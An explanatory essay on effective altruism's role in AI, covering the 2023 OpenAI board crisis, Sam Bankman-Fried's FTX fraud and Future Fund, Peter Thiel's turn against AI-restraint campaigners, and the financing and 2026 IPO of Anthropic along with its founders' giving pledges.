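Two of the four votes to dismiss Altman came from people in the effective altruism movement. Toner probably would not have been on the board without Open Philanthropy's grant, and without her vote there would have been no majority. In that limited sense, effective altruism was one of the causes of the dismissal.

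Effective altruism does not seem to have been the motive for Altman's dismissal or the source of the plan. Sutskever started the process, and he had recently been willing to remove Toner, which would be odd if the two were conspiring. D'Angelo probably asked for the memo. Both men shared some of the movement's beliefs about AI but were not otherwise effective altruists.

The talks with Anthropic are the best evidence for a plot, since Karnofsky had married one of Anthropic's founders and Toner had worked for his organisation. But the talks began after the dismissal and soon failed over practical problems. If the directors had removed Altman to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, they would presumably have dealt with some of those problems first.

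The belief that AGI could be catastrophic may have mattered more once the crisis began. Directors of an ordinary company would have found it very hard to argue that destroying the company was consistent with their duty. Toner could argue this because OpenAI's stated duty was to humanity. But Altman, Musk and the other founders, who were not effective altruists, had given OpenAI that duty and had created the power the directors were using for people who took the danger seriously.

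The directors' mistakes were more ordinary. Toner acknowledged that the board had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, and had not consulted Microsoft or other investors. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors were "inexperienced" in board matters. They had some reason for secrecy, since they feared Altman would outmanoeuvre them if he found out, but it left the staff and Microsoft unprepared for the news. During the crisis, the directors gave the public no example of what Altman had done.

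### The backlash

Some of OpenAI's backers had not been worried about its structure. Earlier that month, Microsoft's president had argued that OpenAI's nonprofit status made it more trustworthy than Meta. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was among the first to invest in the for-profit arm, told a conference days before the dismissal that people "get hung up on structure." The dismissal put most of his investment's value at risk, and the four directors responsible had no duty to protect it. Khosla publicly blamed their effective altruism, which he called a religion.

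Jaan Tallinn drew a different lesson, telling Semafor that the crisis showed the fragility of "voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that "the world should not rely on such governance working as intended." Semafor took this to mean that he was questioning whether companies should be run on the movement's philosophy. But he may have been objecting more to the schemes being voluntary, since his Future of Life Institute had wanted governments to impose its six-month pause if companies would not agree to it. The case for outside regulation is stronger if a company's own safeguards can collapse in five days.

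His description of the scheme as "EA-motivated" is only partly right, because OpenAI's founders had designed it without the movement's involvement. His point applies equally to any company that promises to restrain itself, including Anthropic, in which he had invested.

Semafor's reporter criticised the movement for relying too much on its own members. She thought people in AI safety had cut themselves off from experts in fields such as biosecurity, and from civil society groups that studied bias and privacy. The directors had apparently made the same mistake, since an early report said they acted without advice from lawyers or communications staff. Her criticism of the board's preparation is convincing, but it has little bearing on whether AGI is dangerous.

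The most hostile reaction came from supporters of effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a loose online movement whose name is a play on effective altruism. It began in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". Its followers want AI to develop as fast as possible and trust competition more than regulators or boards to deal with the risks. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar case in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a month before Altman's dismissal. He argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths from disease, accidents and war that AI could have prevented.

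Effective altruists can accept the form of this argument, since it weighs the lives that AI might save against the lives it might end. The disagreement is mainly about the probability of catastrophe. If the chance is negligible, the main effect of delay is to let people die whom AI could have saved. If it is several per cent, a delay that substantially reduced it could be justified even if a great many people died of disease in the meantime, and even if future generations are given no weight. The failure of OpenAI's board embarrassed effective altruists, but it wasn't evidence about that probability.

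In March 2024 OpenAI put Altman back on its board and added three directors: a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former general counsel of Sony and the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo remained. One critic concerned about AI safety complained that losing the board seat had destroyed all the value of the 2017 grant, and that nobody seemed to have fought very hard to keep the seat.

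## Sam Bankman-Fried and Peter Thiel: a committed member and a funder who left

Sam Bankman-Fried was a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met William MacAskill for lunch in 2012. Ten years later he was worth more than $20 billion and had promised almost all of it to charity. He is now serving 25 years in prison for fraud. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave money to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute when few other rich people took it seriously, and now considers the campaign to restrain AI itself dangerous.

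### The argument for earning to give

MacAskill had just helped set up 80,000 Hours and was visiting universities to talk about careers. He told Greenberg (2024), in *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?*, that someone put him in touch with Bankman-Fried, who had been active on an online forum about utilitarian ethics. Bankman-Fried's parents, both Stanford law professors, had brought him up to judge actions by their consequences. He was campaigning for animals and already considering politics, journalism, or earning money to give away.

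The best-known account of the lunch comes from *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex* (Fisher, 2022), a flattering profile published by Sequoia, a venture capital firm that had invested in Bankman-Fried's company. In this account, MacAskill put the cost of saving a life at $2,000, so a million dollars would save 500 people and a billion would save half a million. Bankman-Fried replied, "Yep. That makes sense."

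That is about half of what GiveWell estimates today, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact price. MacAskill made it more formally in a 2013 paper, which Karen Hao summarises in *Gods and Demons*:

1. A graduate who gets rich could pay for two charity workers.
2. By choosing carefully, the graduate could fund charities ten times as cost-effective as the one he would otherwise have worked for. He now does 20 times as much good.
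3. If he had taken the charity job himself, half the good he did would have happened anyway, because someone else would have done the work. His own contribution would have been only half a worker's.
4. Twenty divided by a half is 40, so earning to give does 40 times as much good.

Hao calls the numbers arbitrary, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the charities were only twice as cost-effective, the advantage would fall from 40 to eight. The third step is the most useful part of the argument, since people choosing a career often forget that somebody else would have taken the job. The argument's biggest weakness is that it ignores any harm the well-paid job might do and the possibility that the donor will stop giving.

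Bankman-Fried took the advice and got an internship, and later a permanent job, at Jane Street, a trading firm that, according to Fisher, MacAskill had suggested. He gave away about half his income, mostly to animal welfare and to two of the movement's organisations, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours.

### The movement's money and staff at Alameda

In 2017 Bankman-Fried decided that his job at Jane Street was too safe. Traders there learned to be "risk-neutral", which means valuing a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $100 equally. He applied this rule to his career and concluded that he should accept a high chance of failure for a small chance of an enormous fortune.

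Bankman-Fried moved to Berkeley, where the Centre for Effective Altruism had offered him a job, and noticed that Bitcoin cost more in Japan and South Korea than in the United States. His new firm, Alameda Research, traded on the price difference. The first fifteen people he hired were all effective altruists, and the firm was to give half its profits to charities the movement approved of. "All the employees, all the funding—everything was EA to start with," his colleague Nishad Singh told Fisher.

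Two of the movement's donors supplied most of Alameda's funding. Semafor's *Charity-linked money launched Sam Bankman-Fried’s empire* (2022) reports that Jaan Tallinn lent it $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether, and Luke Ding, a former currency trader, lent $6 million. Cryptocurrency investors outside the movement had not taken the firm seriously.

The lenders charged 43% annual interest, which on $116 million comes to about $137,000 a day. Alameda had estimated its profits that January at $133,000 a day. It could afford the loans only if it made far more money with the extra capital, and Bankman-Fried thought it was easy to earn 1% a day.

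Instead, Alameda lost about $20 million within a month. Semafor's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s hedge fund was always a disaster* (2022) describes an internal review in which Bankman-Fried listed the causes. Alameda lost $2.5 million while converting Tallinn's ether into cash, because the price fell and it hadn't hedged properly. It also mislaid $10 million in coins, which lost at least $3 million in value while they were missing. Borrowing costs made up more than half the total, with $9 million in interest and a $2.2 million fee to Tallinn.

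In March 2018 Ding told Bankman-Fried that he and Tallinn wanted most of their money back. Alameda couldn't pay all the interest it owed, so it returned about 80% of the loans and negotiated a lower rate on the rest.

Tallinn told Semafor that he had never heard of any mismanagement and that he had recalled the loans mainly because Bankman-Fried seemed to have found other financing. This is hard to reconcile with Alameda's difficulty paying him. But Ding was the one who visited the office, so Tallinn may not have known why the firm was short of money.

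About half of Alameda's staff left that spring. They had called Bankman-Fried reckless and said he would increase his bets rather than accept a lower return. Some had asked the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, on which he sat, to remove him from his position. Semafor reports that MacAskill and others backed him instead, but MacAskill told Greenberg that he had not taken sides and was mainly in touch with the people who left.

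The warning was serious, but it wasn't evidence of theft. Some of the critics later decided they had misjudged him, and one kept most of his life savings at FTX, the exchange Bankman-Fried founded in 2019.

Semafor's reporter concluded that effective altruism had created Bankman-Fried. This is a fair description of his first year in business, when he might not have raised $100 million anywhere else. But FTX later raised a billion dollars in a single round from ordinary investors seeking a profit, including Sequoia, who also failed to notice anything wrong.

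### The FTX Future Fund

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen introduced Bankman-Fried as "perhaps, the world's leading practitioner of earning money to give it away" (Cowen (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*). The next month Bankman-Fried and three colleagues, Singh, Caroline Ellison and Gary Wang, backed a new grantmaker, the Future Fund. It announced that it would give at least $100 million that year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and could give as much as $1 billion (Future Fund (2022)).

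Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, was in charge. MacAskill, an unpaid adviser, persuaded Bankman-Fried not to call the whole operation the FTX Foundation, because he didn't want work on existential risk tied to a cryptocurrency company.

The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of their own, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and typically reviewed their proposed grants within 72 hours. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received $20 million (15%), biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million, and effective altruism itself received $34 million. FTX also bought shares in Anthropic.

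In September the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Future Fund published the probabilities that it wanted people to attack:

| Claim | The fund's estimate | Estimates that would win $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it causes extinction or a comparable disaster | 15% | 7% or 35% |

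Few donors have been so specific about what would show they were wrong. The fund would judge the entries itself, but a separate panel of forecasters could identify entries it had unfairly rejected. One commenter noticed, though, that nobody could win by showing that another cause deserved the money more even if the fund was right about AI. Effective altruists are supposed to compare causes in this way.

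The estimates were Beckstead's own and didn't necessarily represent the donors' views. Bankman-Fried's early donations had gone mainly to animals, and there is little evidence of how he came to care about AI. Like Cari Tuna, he seems to have come to it through the movement and relied heavily on the judgement of people he trusted.

### The collapse

In November 2022 a leaked balance sheet from Alameda frightened FTX's customers, who rushed to withdraw their money and found they couldn't. FTX had let Alameda use their deposits, which an exchange, unlike a bank, is supposed to keep rather than lend out. More than a million people lost access to their money, which for some was most of their savings.

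The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, writing that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised (Reynolds (2022), *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Other recipients of Bankman-Fried's money had to look for replacement funding, including the investigative news organisation ProPublica, to which his family foundation had awarded $5 million (Fortune (2022)). The AI prizes also lapsed, and Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a successor contest with $225,000 in prizes.

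All four of the Future Fund's named donors were convicted of crimes. Ellison, Wang and Singh pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023. At his sentencing, the judge said Bankman-Fried had repeatedly lied on the witness stand, and counted losses of $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. The total of $11 billion was more than 80 times what the fund had given away by June 2022.

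An appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction in June 2026. It found that he had used FTX as his "own personal piggy bank" while assuring customers that their money was safe (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026). He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

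### Did his ethics lead to the fraud?

Bankman-Fried held an extreme version of the movement's rule about expected value. "I think it's hard to justify being risk-averse on your own personal impact," he told Fisher, unless the reasons were personal. Greenberg recalls an interview in which Bankman-Fried said he was willing to bet the entire world if the odds were slightly in his favour.

Such bets are disastrous when repeated. Suppose a gambler has a 51% chance of doubling all their money and a 49% chance of losing it. Each bet has a positive expected value, so a strictly risk-neutral person always plays again. After ten rounds the expected total is 22% higher than at the start, but the gambler has only a one-in-840 chance of having 1,024 times as much and otherwise has nothing.

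A utilitarian has a good reason to refuse the bet even if only money for charity is at stake. Once the best projects are funded, further money has to go to worse ones, so doubling a very large fortune does less than twice as much good. Bankman-Fried was also betting customers' money without their consent.

Bankman-Fried seems to have had little respect for moral rules. In May 2012, in an online discussion about stealing in order to give, he wrote that he wasn't sure he understood "what the paradox is here." He probably wrote this before he met MacAskill, so he probably didn't learn this attitude from him. After FTX collapsed, he called ethics a "dumb game".

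MacAskill had feared that the trial would uncover a spreadsheet weighing the costs and benefits of fraud. It didn't, and he gave Greenberg several reasons to doubt that Bankman-Fried had made such a calculation. The fraud was a terrible choice by utilitarian standards. Utilitarian philosophers since John Stuart Mill have advised people to keep to strong moral rules, because someone who thinks he has found an exception is usually mistaken. Bankman-Fried had once dismissed as obvious a Yudkowsky essay that made this point. Eugene Soltes, who studies white-collar crime at Harvard Business School, finds that executives rarely plan their frauds carefully and tend to drift into them while everyone around them is praising them.

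MacAskill recruited Bankman-Fried and advised his fund, so he has an interest in this conclusion. His first reason is also weaker than it looks, because a gamble that ends terribly may have seemed worthwhile to the gambler. The missing spreadsheet is better evidence than it would be for most people, because Bankman-Fried did use a spreadsheet after the 2018 walkout to put a dollar value on his colleagues' grief, and he concluded that Alameda's effect on the world had been close to neutral. But he would have had an obvious reason not to write down a plan to commit a crime.

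Greenberg thinks Bankman-Fried's personality mattered, and suspects he feels little empathy or guilt. MacAskill thinks this is possible, but says depression or something else could also explain why Bankman-Fried seemed so emotionally flat.

Bankman-Fried's ethics probably explain the risks he took better than his lies. They gave him a reason to want an almost unlimited fortune and to treat caution as selfish, and both made a crisis more likely. They don't explain why he deceived customers, which people do for ordinary reasons such as pride and fear of ruin. The appeals court found that he had spent customers' funds on property, political donations and investments, so not all the money went to good causes. MacAskill concedes that the philosophy may have contributed indirectly, by making Bankman-Fried careless about losses or letting him feel that his good works excused him.

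Some evidence suggests that Bankman-Fried's commitment to effective altruism was sincere. MacAskill said that if Bankman-Fried was pretending, it was "the most wild long con ever." Bankman-Fried had given away half his salary years before he was well known outside the movement.

### What changed afterwards

Effective Ventures, the charity behind several of the movement's main organisations, hired a law firm to investigate its links with FTX. It told people closely involved, including board member MacAskill, not to discuss the matter until the investigation was over, so he did not give his full account until April 2024. He had thought there was about a 20% chance that the scandal would end effective altruism.

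MacAskill's main lesson was about oversight. He had assumed that people who were vegan and gave away most of their income would also be unusually honest, but he now assumes that effective altruists are about average in such respects unless there is good evidence otherwise. He says the movement's organisations pay more attention to governance, and contrasts this with FTX, which he had heard had no board.

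He draws the same conclusion about AI companies, that having someone who can check what their leaders do matters more than having leaders who worry about AI. What happened at OpenAI only partly supports him, because the board could dismiss Sam Altman but couldn't stop him from returning.

The scandal also made the movement's name a liability. According to *Gods and Demons*, many people in the technology industry quickly disowned the movement but kept its social networks, vocabulary and fears about AI. Someone who refused to be called an effective altruist in 2021 may have disagreed with the movement, but after November 2022 he might have agreed with all of it and just not wanted to be associated with Bankman-Fried.

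### Peter Thiel changes sides

Thiel became involved earlier and at first gave more to work on superintelligence than better-known supporters did. Popular Science reported that by 2018 his foundation had given MIRI $1.6 million, more than twice Tallinn's total at the time. He also spoke at early gatherings of effective altruists.

None of this shows that Thiel accepted the movement's methods. Yudkowsky's institute originally set out to speed up AI, and Thiel has long complained that technological progress outside computing has been too slow since about 1970. An organisation that expected machines to transform the world would have appealed to him for that reason alone. As its leaders became more convinced that nobody should build superintelligence, they came closer to supporting the stagnation he fears.

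Thiel explained his objection in religious terms in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and the press obtained recordings. The lectures were about the Antichrist, who in Christian prophecy gains power over the whole world shortly before its end. Thiel argued that such a figure would rise today by talking constantly about catastrophe, from AI, nuclear war or climate change, and by promising safety in return for control. He said that people in earlier centuries might have imagined a wicked scientist, but that the Antichrist would now be someone who wanted to stop science, and he gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples.

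A serious version of this argument can be made without theology. Altman has argued that a ban on superintelligence would need something like global surveillance, and an authority with that power could become an inescapable tyranny. Effective altruists have a similar worry, and the Future Fund listed the concentration of power as one of the two great dangers from AI, alongside losing control of it. Effective altruists differ from Thiel mainly in thinking that AI itself could give a small group that kind of power, even if no government tried to stop AI development.

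Thiel's version is weaker when he treats every call for restraint as a step towards world government. Countries have limited nuclear and chemical weapons by treaty without creating one. Comparing Yudkowsky to the Antichrist also doesn't show that Yudkowsky is wrong about superintelligence. Thiel invests in technology companies, including ones that sell AI, so strict limits could cost him money.

Thiel's objection to organised philanthropy is more political. Reuters reported that in the same lectures he said he had urged Elon Musk to withdraw from the Giving Pledge, because the money would end up with left-wing nonprofits chosen by Bill Gates. In fact, signatories decide for themselves where to give, and the pledge isn't an effective altruist scheme. But Thiel's advice is the opposite of what MacAskill told Bankman-Fried at lunch, that the point of a fortune is to give it away.

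Neither man's early giving was a good guide to what he would do about AI. Bankman-Fried first gave to animal causes and later funded prizes about AGI. Thiel, an early funder of work on superintelligence, now attacks the man whose institute he supported. Judging by the size of their gifts to MIRI, Thiel would have seemed more committed to its cause than Tallinn in 2018, but in December 2026 Tallinn was still asking governments to stop the training of new models.

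## The financing of Anthropic and the fortunes it made

In early 2021 Dario Amodei, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, needed money for a new AI company, Anthropic, which now makes the Claude models. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) recounts that Jaan Tallinn was one of the investors he approached. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, in which Dustin Moskovitz also invested, and Sam Bankman-Fried led the second. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

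### Why they left OpenAI

Amodei's sister Daniela, OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, left with him, and at least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic counts seven founders: the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. All seven, profiled in The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026), came from OpenAI and still lead Anthropic.

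inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* repeats the usual explanation that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction on AI safety. That explanation is probably incomplete. Amodei had also compiled memos about Sam Altman's conduct, so part of the disagreement may have been about whether Altman could be trusted.

The founders had no objection to building powerful AI, so people who thought the race to AGI was itself the danger had little reason to welcome the company. Members of the team had worked on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and on "scaling laws", which describe how models improve as developers add data and computing power. In its first funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) promised "more capable, general, and reliable" systems and research on how to understand and steer them.

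### The first $704 million

The first round, in May 2021, raised $124 million. Besides Tallinn and Moskovitz, the investors included James McClave, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic didn't publish how much each of them invested.

Tallinn had already backed DeepMind in the hope that careful people would reach AGI first. Moskovitz's reasons are less well documented, but he was connected to the founders through Open Philanthropy, which Dario Amodei had advised and Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, helped to run. Effective altruism had introduced Anthropic's founders to some of the few people who were both very rich and worried about AI. But the company could also attract investors from outside the movement, such as Schmidt.

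The second round, in 2022, depended much more heavily on the movement. Anthropic raised $580 million, and Bankman-Fried's firm supplied about $500 million (86%). Tallinn and Bankman-Fried's colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time.

Bankman-Fried was already funding work on AI's dangers, and a stake in a company that studied them might also earn him money to give away. Amodei was wary of him, and has since said that he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. Some of the $500 million may have belonged to FTX's customers, since Bankman-Fried spent part of their deposits on investments.

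### What became of the early shares

After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate held about 8% of Anthropic. The estate sold most of these shares in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and the rest a few months later for about $450 million. Together the sales brought in more than two and a half times what FTX had paid.

The shares would be worth far more today. Anthropic has issued many new shares since 2024, which reduces each existing holder's percentage. If this had halved the estate's stake to 4%, the stake would still have been worth $60 billion at the listing, over five times the $11 billion that FTX's customers, investors and lenders lost. Selling was still reasonable, because the estate's job was to repay creditors, and keeping the shares would have meant gambling with their money again, as Bankman-Fried had.

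Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, transferred their shares to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. They haven't disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders can't see what the shares will pay for. But a nonprofit can't pass the gains back to its donors, so the transfer is a much firmer commitment than a promise to give later.

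Tallinn kept a stake in Anthropic that Forbes has valued at $18.3 billion. That is a little over 1% of the company and more than 350 times what he gave away in grants in 2024.

### Are the founders effective altruists?

Dario Amodei was using effective altruism's methods before the movement had a name. In a 2010 guest post for GiveWell's blog, he considered whether to give $10,000 to a charity that treated tuberculosis in adults or one that vaccinated children in Africa. He leaned towards the first because he thought an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death", though he later changed his mind. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, retells this from a New York Times investigation that traced Amodei's involvement with GiveWell back to 2008.

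Jared Kaplan remembers a similar conversation with Amodei, when both were doctoral students sharing a car to an event. They spent the drive discussing how to investigate which charities "could do the most good." Kaplan joked in 2025 that "we had so much largesse to, sort of, disperse," though neither had much to give.

The website for Daniela's wedding to Karnofsky described the couple as "both excited about effective altruism." The Times reported that other founders were also strongly interested in the movement when they lived together in San Francisco.

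The Amodeis have publicly distanced themselves from effective altruism. Dario said in 2023 that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it." In 2025 Daniela told Wired, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism." She said she didn't identify with the term and thought it was a bit outdated.

Shultz thinks they are being disingenuous, and Daniela's answer does sound odd from someone married to one of the movement's leaders. Both also have good reasons to avoid the name, which Bankman-Fried had made an embarrassment and which has since become a political problem. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, and that a former official listed Amodei's remark about infants among the "insane beliefs" of people at Anthropic.

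None of this proves that the denials are false. A remark from 2010 is poor evidence of what somebody thinks now, because people can change their minds over ten years. They can also dislike a movement's culture while agreeing with its calculations.

The company's treatment of giving is better evidence, though it is mixed. About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a programme in which the company adds to the shares they donate. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) reports that one former employee recalls an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity, and being unsure whether the job depended on his answer. Both practices are close to earning to give.

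However, Anthropic has promised $50 million to nonprofits around San Francisco, and its first grants went to groups including a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. At least one founder also plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children, according to the US Treasury secretary. These may be gestures of goodwill towards neighbours and the government, but a strict effective altruist would favour causes such as malaria nets.

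Dario Amodei was an effective altruist in the 2010s by any reasonable test, because he chose charities by the movement's methods and worked with its largest funder. Daniela probably was too. The evidence about the other five founders is thinner and mostly second-hand. It will be easier to tell whether the Amodeis have changed their views, or only how they describe them, once they start giving away their shares.

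### The listing and the promises

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, more than any company before it, by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes how the price reached $111.50 when trading opened on 19 November and had fallen to $87.64 four days later. The valuation reflected very fast revenue growth, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

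Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each founder has about 240 million shares. At $83 a share, these were worth around $20 billion, which matches the figure in CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026).

All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropy. If they do, each will still have about $4 billion. Amodei explained the pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society." His argument is about inequality and democracy, and it doesn't depend on effective altruism.

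Anthropic's founders won't have to give up control of the company to fulfil their giving pledge, so a common reason for billionaires to put off giving doesn't apply to them. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a company owned by the founders holds a special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes as long as he or she retains 2% of the ordinary shares held at the listing.

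Anthropic separately committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund in October. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to ordinary charities or pay "specific populations" directly, and the company gives the example of workers harmed by AI. The fund may not use its Anthropic shares to pay for lobbying or political donations.

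The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. American charitable foundations must pay out a minimum share of their assets every year and publish their tax returns, but this fund does neither. "Decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary," Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told AFP (*From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026). Anthropic says it will report on what the fund does.

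### How much could reach effective altruist causes

On the day of the listing, TechCrunch estimated that charity could receive $156 billion, based on a price of $95 a share and excluding the founders' pledge. The table recalculates TechCrunch's figures at the more cautious offer price of $83 and includes the pledge.

| Source of the shares | Value at $83 | How firm the commitment is |
|---|---|---|
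| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares, but to a company it owns, and has set no timetable for spending |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | Staff can't take back shares they have already donated, but many can't yet give most of theirs |
| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | The company's plan sets the ratio, but the amount depends on what employees give |
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Not legally binding; Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent |

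The match is large because Anthropic adds three shares for every one that longer-serving staff donate, though only one for every one that newer staff donate. TechCrunch's figures imply an average match of 2.3 shares for each share donated, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock must belong to longer-serving staff.

The total is $248 billion, but most of it has no particular connection with effective altruism. A rough estimate of the movement's part might go like this:

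1. Leave out the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic has talked mainly about workers, and politicians will be watching where the money goes.
2. Employees' gifts and the match come to $66 billion. If half goes to causes the movement favours, that is $33 billion.
3. Suppose the founders honour half of their $112 billion pledge, and half of what they give goes to such causes. That is $28 billion.
4. Together these make $61 billion.

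Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, gave a little over $1 billion in 2025. $61 billion spread over twenty years would be about three times that amount each year.

Every "half" in this calculation is a guess. If the founders gave nothing and employees gave only a quarter of their money to the movement's causes, the total would be about $17 billion. If the founders gave everything they promised and employees gave three-quarters of their money to those causes, it would be about $106 billion. The total also depends on the share price, which Fortune reported was about 45% above the offer price on 4 December. At that price, the $61 billion estimate would become $88 billion.

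Published forecasts are just as uncertain. Dina (2026) forecast in August that the IPOs of several AI companies could together deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy. The Longterm Wiki (2026) describes a model in which Anthropic alone, valued at $350 billion, would provide between $25 billion and $70 billion after allowing for broken promises. The top of that range would rise proportionally to $300 billion if the company were worth $1.5 trillion, which is more than everything in the table combined. That looks too high, even though the model also counts other holders sympathetic to the movement. The wiki rates the model's quality at 65 out of 100.

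The money will also take time to arrive. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Some donations will go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends grants to charities. The donor gets the tax relief immediately, but the account doesn't have to pay out a minimum amount each year. $248 billion of shares is also three times what Anthropic raised in the largest offering ever, so if donors and charities all tried to sell at once, they would push the price down.

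The founders' promise is the largest item and the least certain. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe." He thinks AI donors may give their money away faster because they believe the danger and the opportunity are urgent.

### A windfall and its critics

Peter Singer calls the new wealth "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. At $5,000 per life saved, spending 1% of the founders' pledge on malaria nets would save more than 220,000 people. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. That is about 6% of the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025.

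Charities are already preparing. In July Coefficient Giving increased its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expects other donors to follow. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged for more mobile phones so that more people can receive its payments. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, warns that spending this much money well "is hard" and won't happen automatically.

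The philosopher Kathleen Stock, a critic of effective altruism, thinks utilitarianism makes it easy to convince yourself that "self-serving actions are for the general good," including buying mansions to impress other potential donors. Shultz complains that effective altruists believe they know better than everyone else where their money should go. He also finds it alienating to put numbers on human lives, as Amodei did in 2010.

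Stock is right about the temptation, and Bankman-Fried is the obvious example. But the potential for abuse doesn't make a theory false, and selfish people can buy mansions without utilitarianism. The objection to numbers is weaker. A donor with $10,000 who chooses between adults with tuberculosis and unvaccinated children is comparing their lives whether or not he writes the comparison down, and writing it down lets other people tell him if he is wrong. Amodei seems to have decided that himself.

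A more serious worry is that much of the research on AI's dangers will soon depend on the success of one AI company. A group that campaigns for a halt to training new models would be asking its own donors to accept a large loss. In most cases, grantees would notice this without any threat from donors. Tallinn is a partial counterexample, because he has called for such a halt while owning $18.3 billion of Anthropic, but it would be unwise to count on every shareholder doing the same.

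Depending on one company is also risky for the recipients. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The movement may now have thousands of donors, but many of them own the same stock. If the stock collapsed, their gifts would all shrink at once, as the FTX grants vanished in 2022. Unlike FTX, Anthropic has publicly traded shares and a real business, and it doesn't hold customers' savings.

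Other shareholders pay for some of this giving. The fund and the match together account for about 1.4 billion shares, or 8% of the company. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* pointed out that the giving was already a large expense in Anthropic's accounts. The prospectus disclosed the programme, so buyers in the listing had fair warning, and a company with a public mission can reasonably ask investors to help pay for it. Shareholders who dislike the causes can sell, but they can't outvote the founders.

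### What Amazon's and Google's money changed

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026. The two rounds led by Tallinn and Bankman-Fried supplied 0.5% of that. Augment puts Amazon's commitments alone at up to $33 billion, nearly fifty times as much as those two rounds. Google also has a large stake, according to Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists both companies among the biggest winners from the IPO.

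Neither company invested because of effective altruism. They sell computing power, and Anthropic buys a great deal of it.

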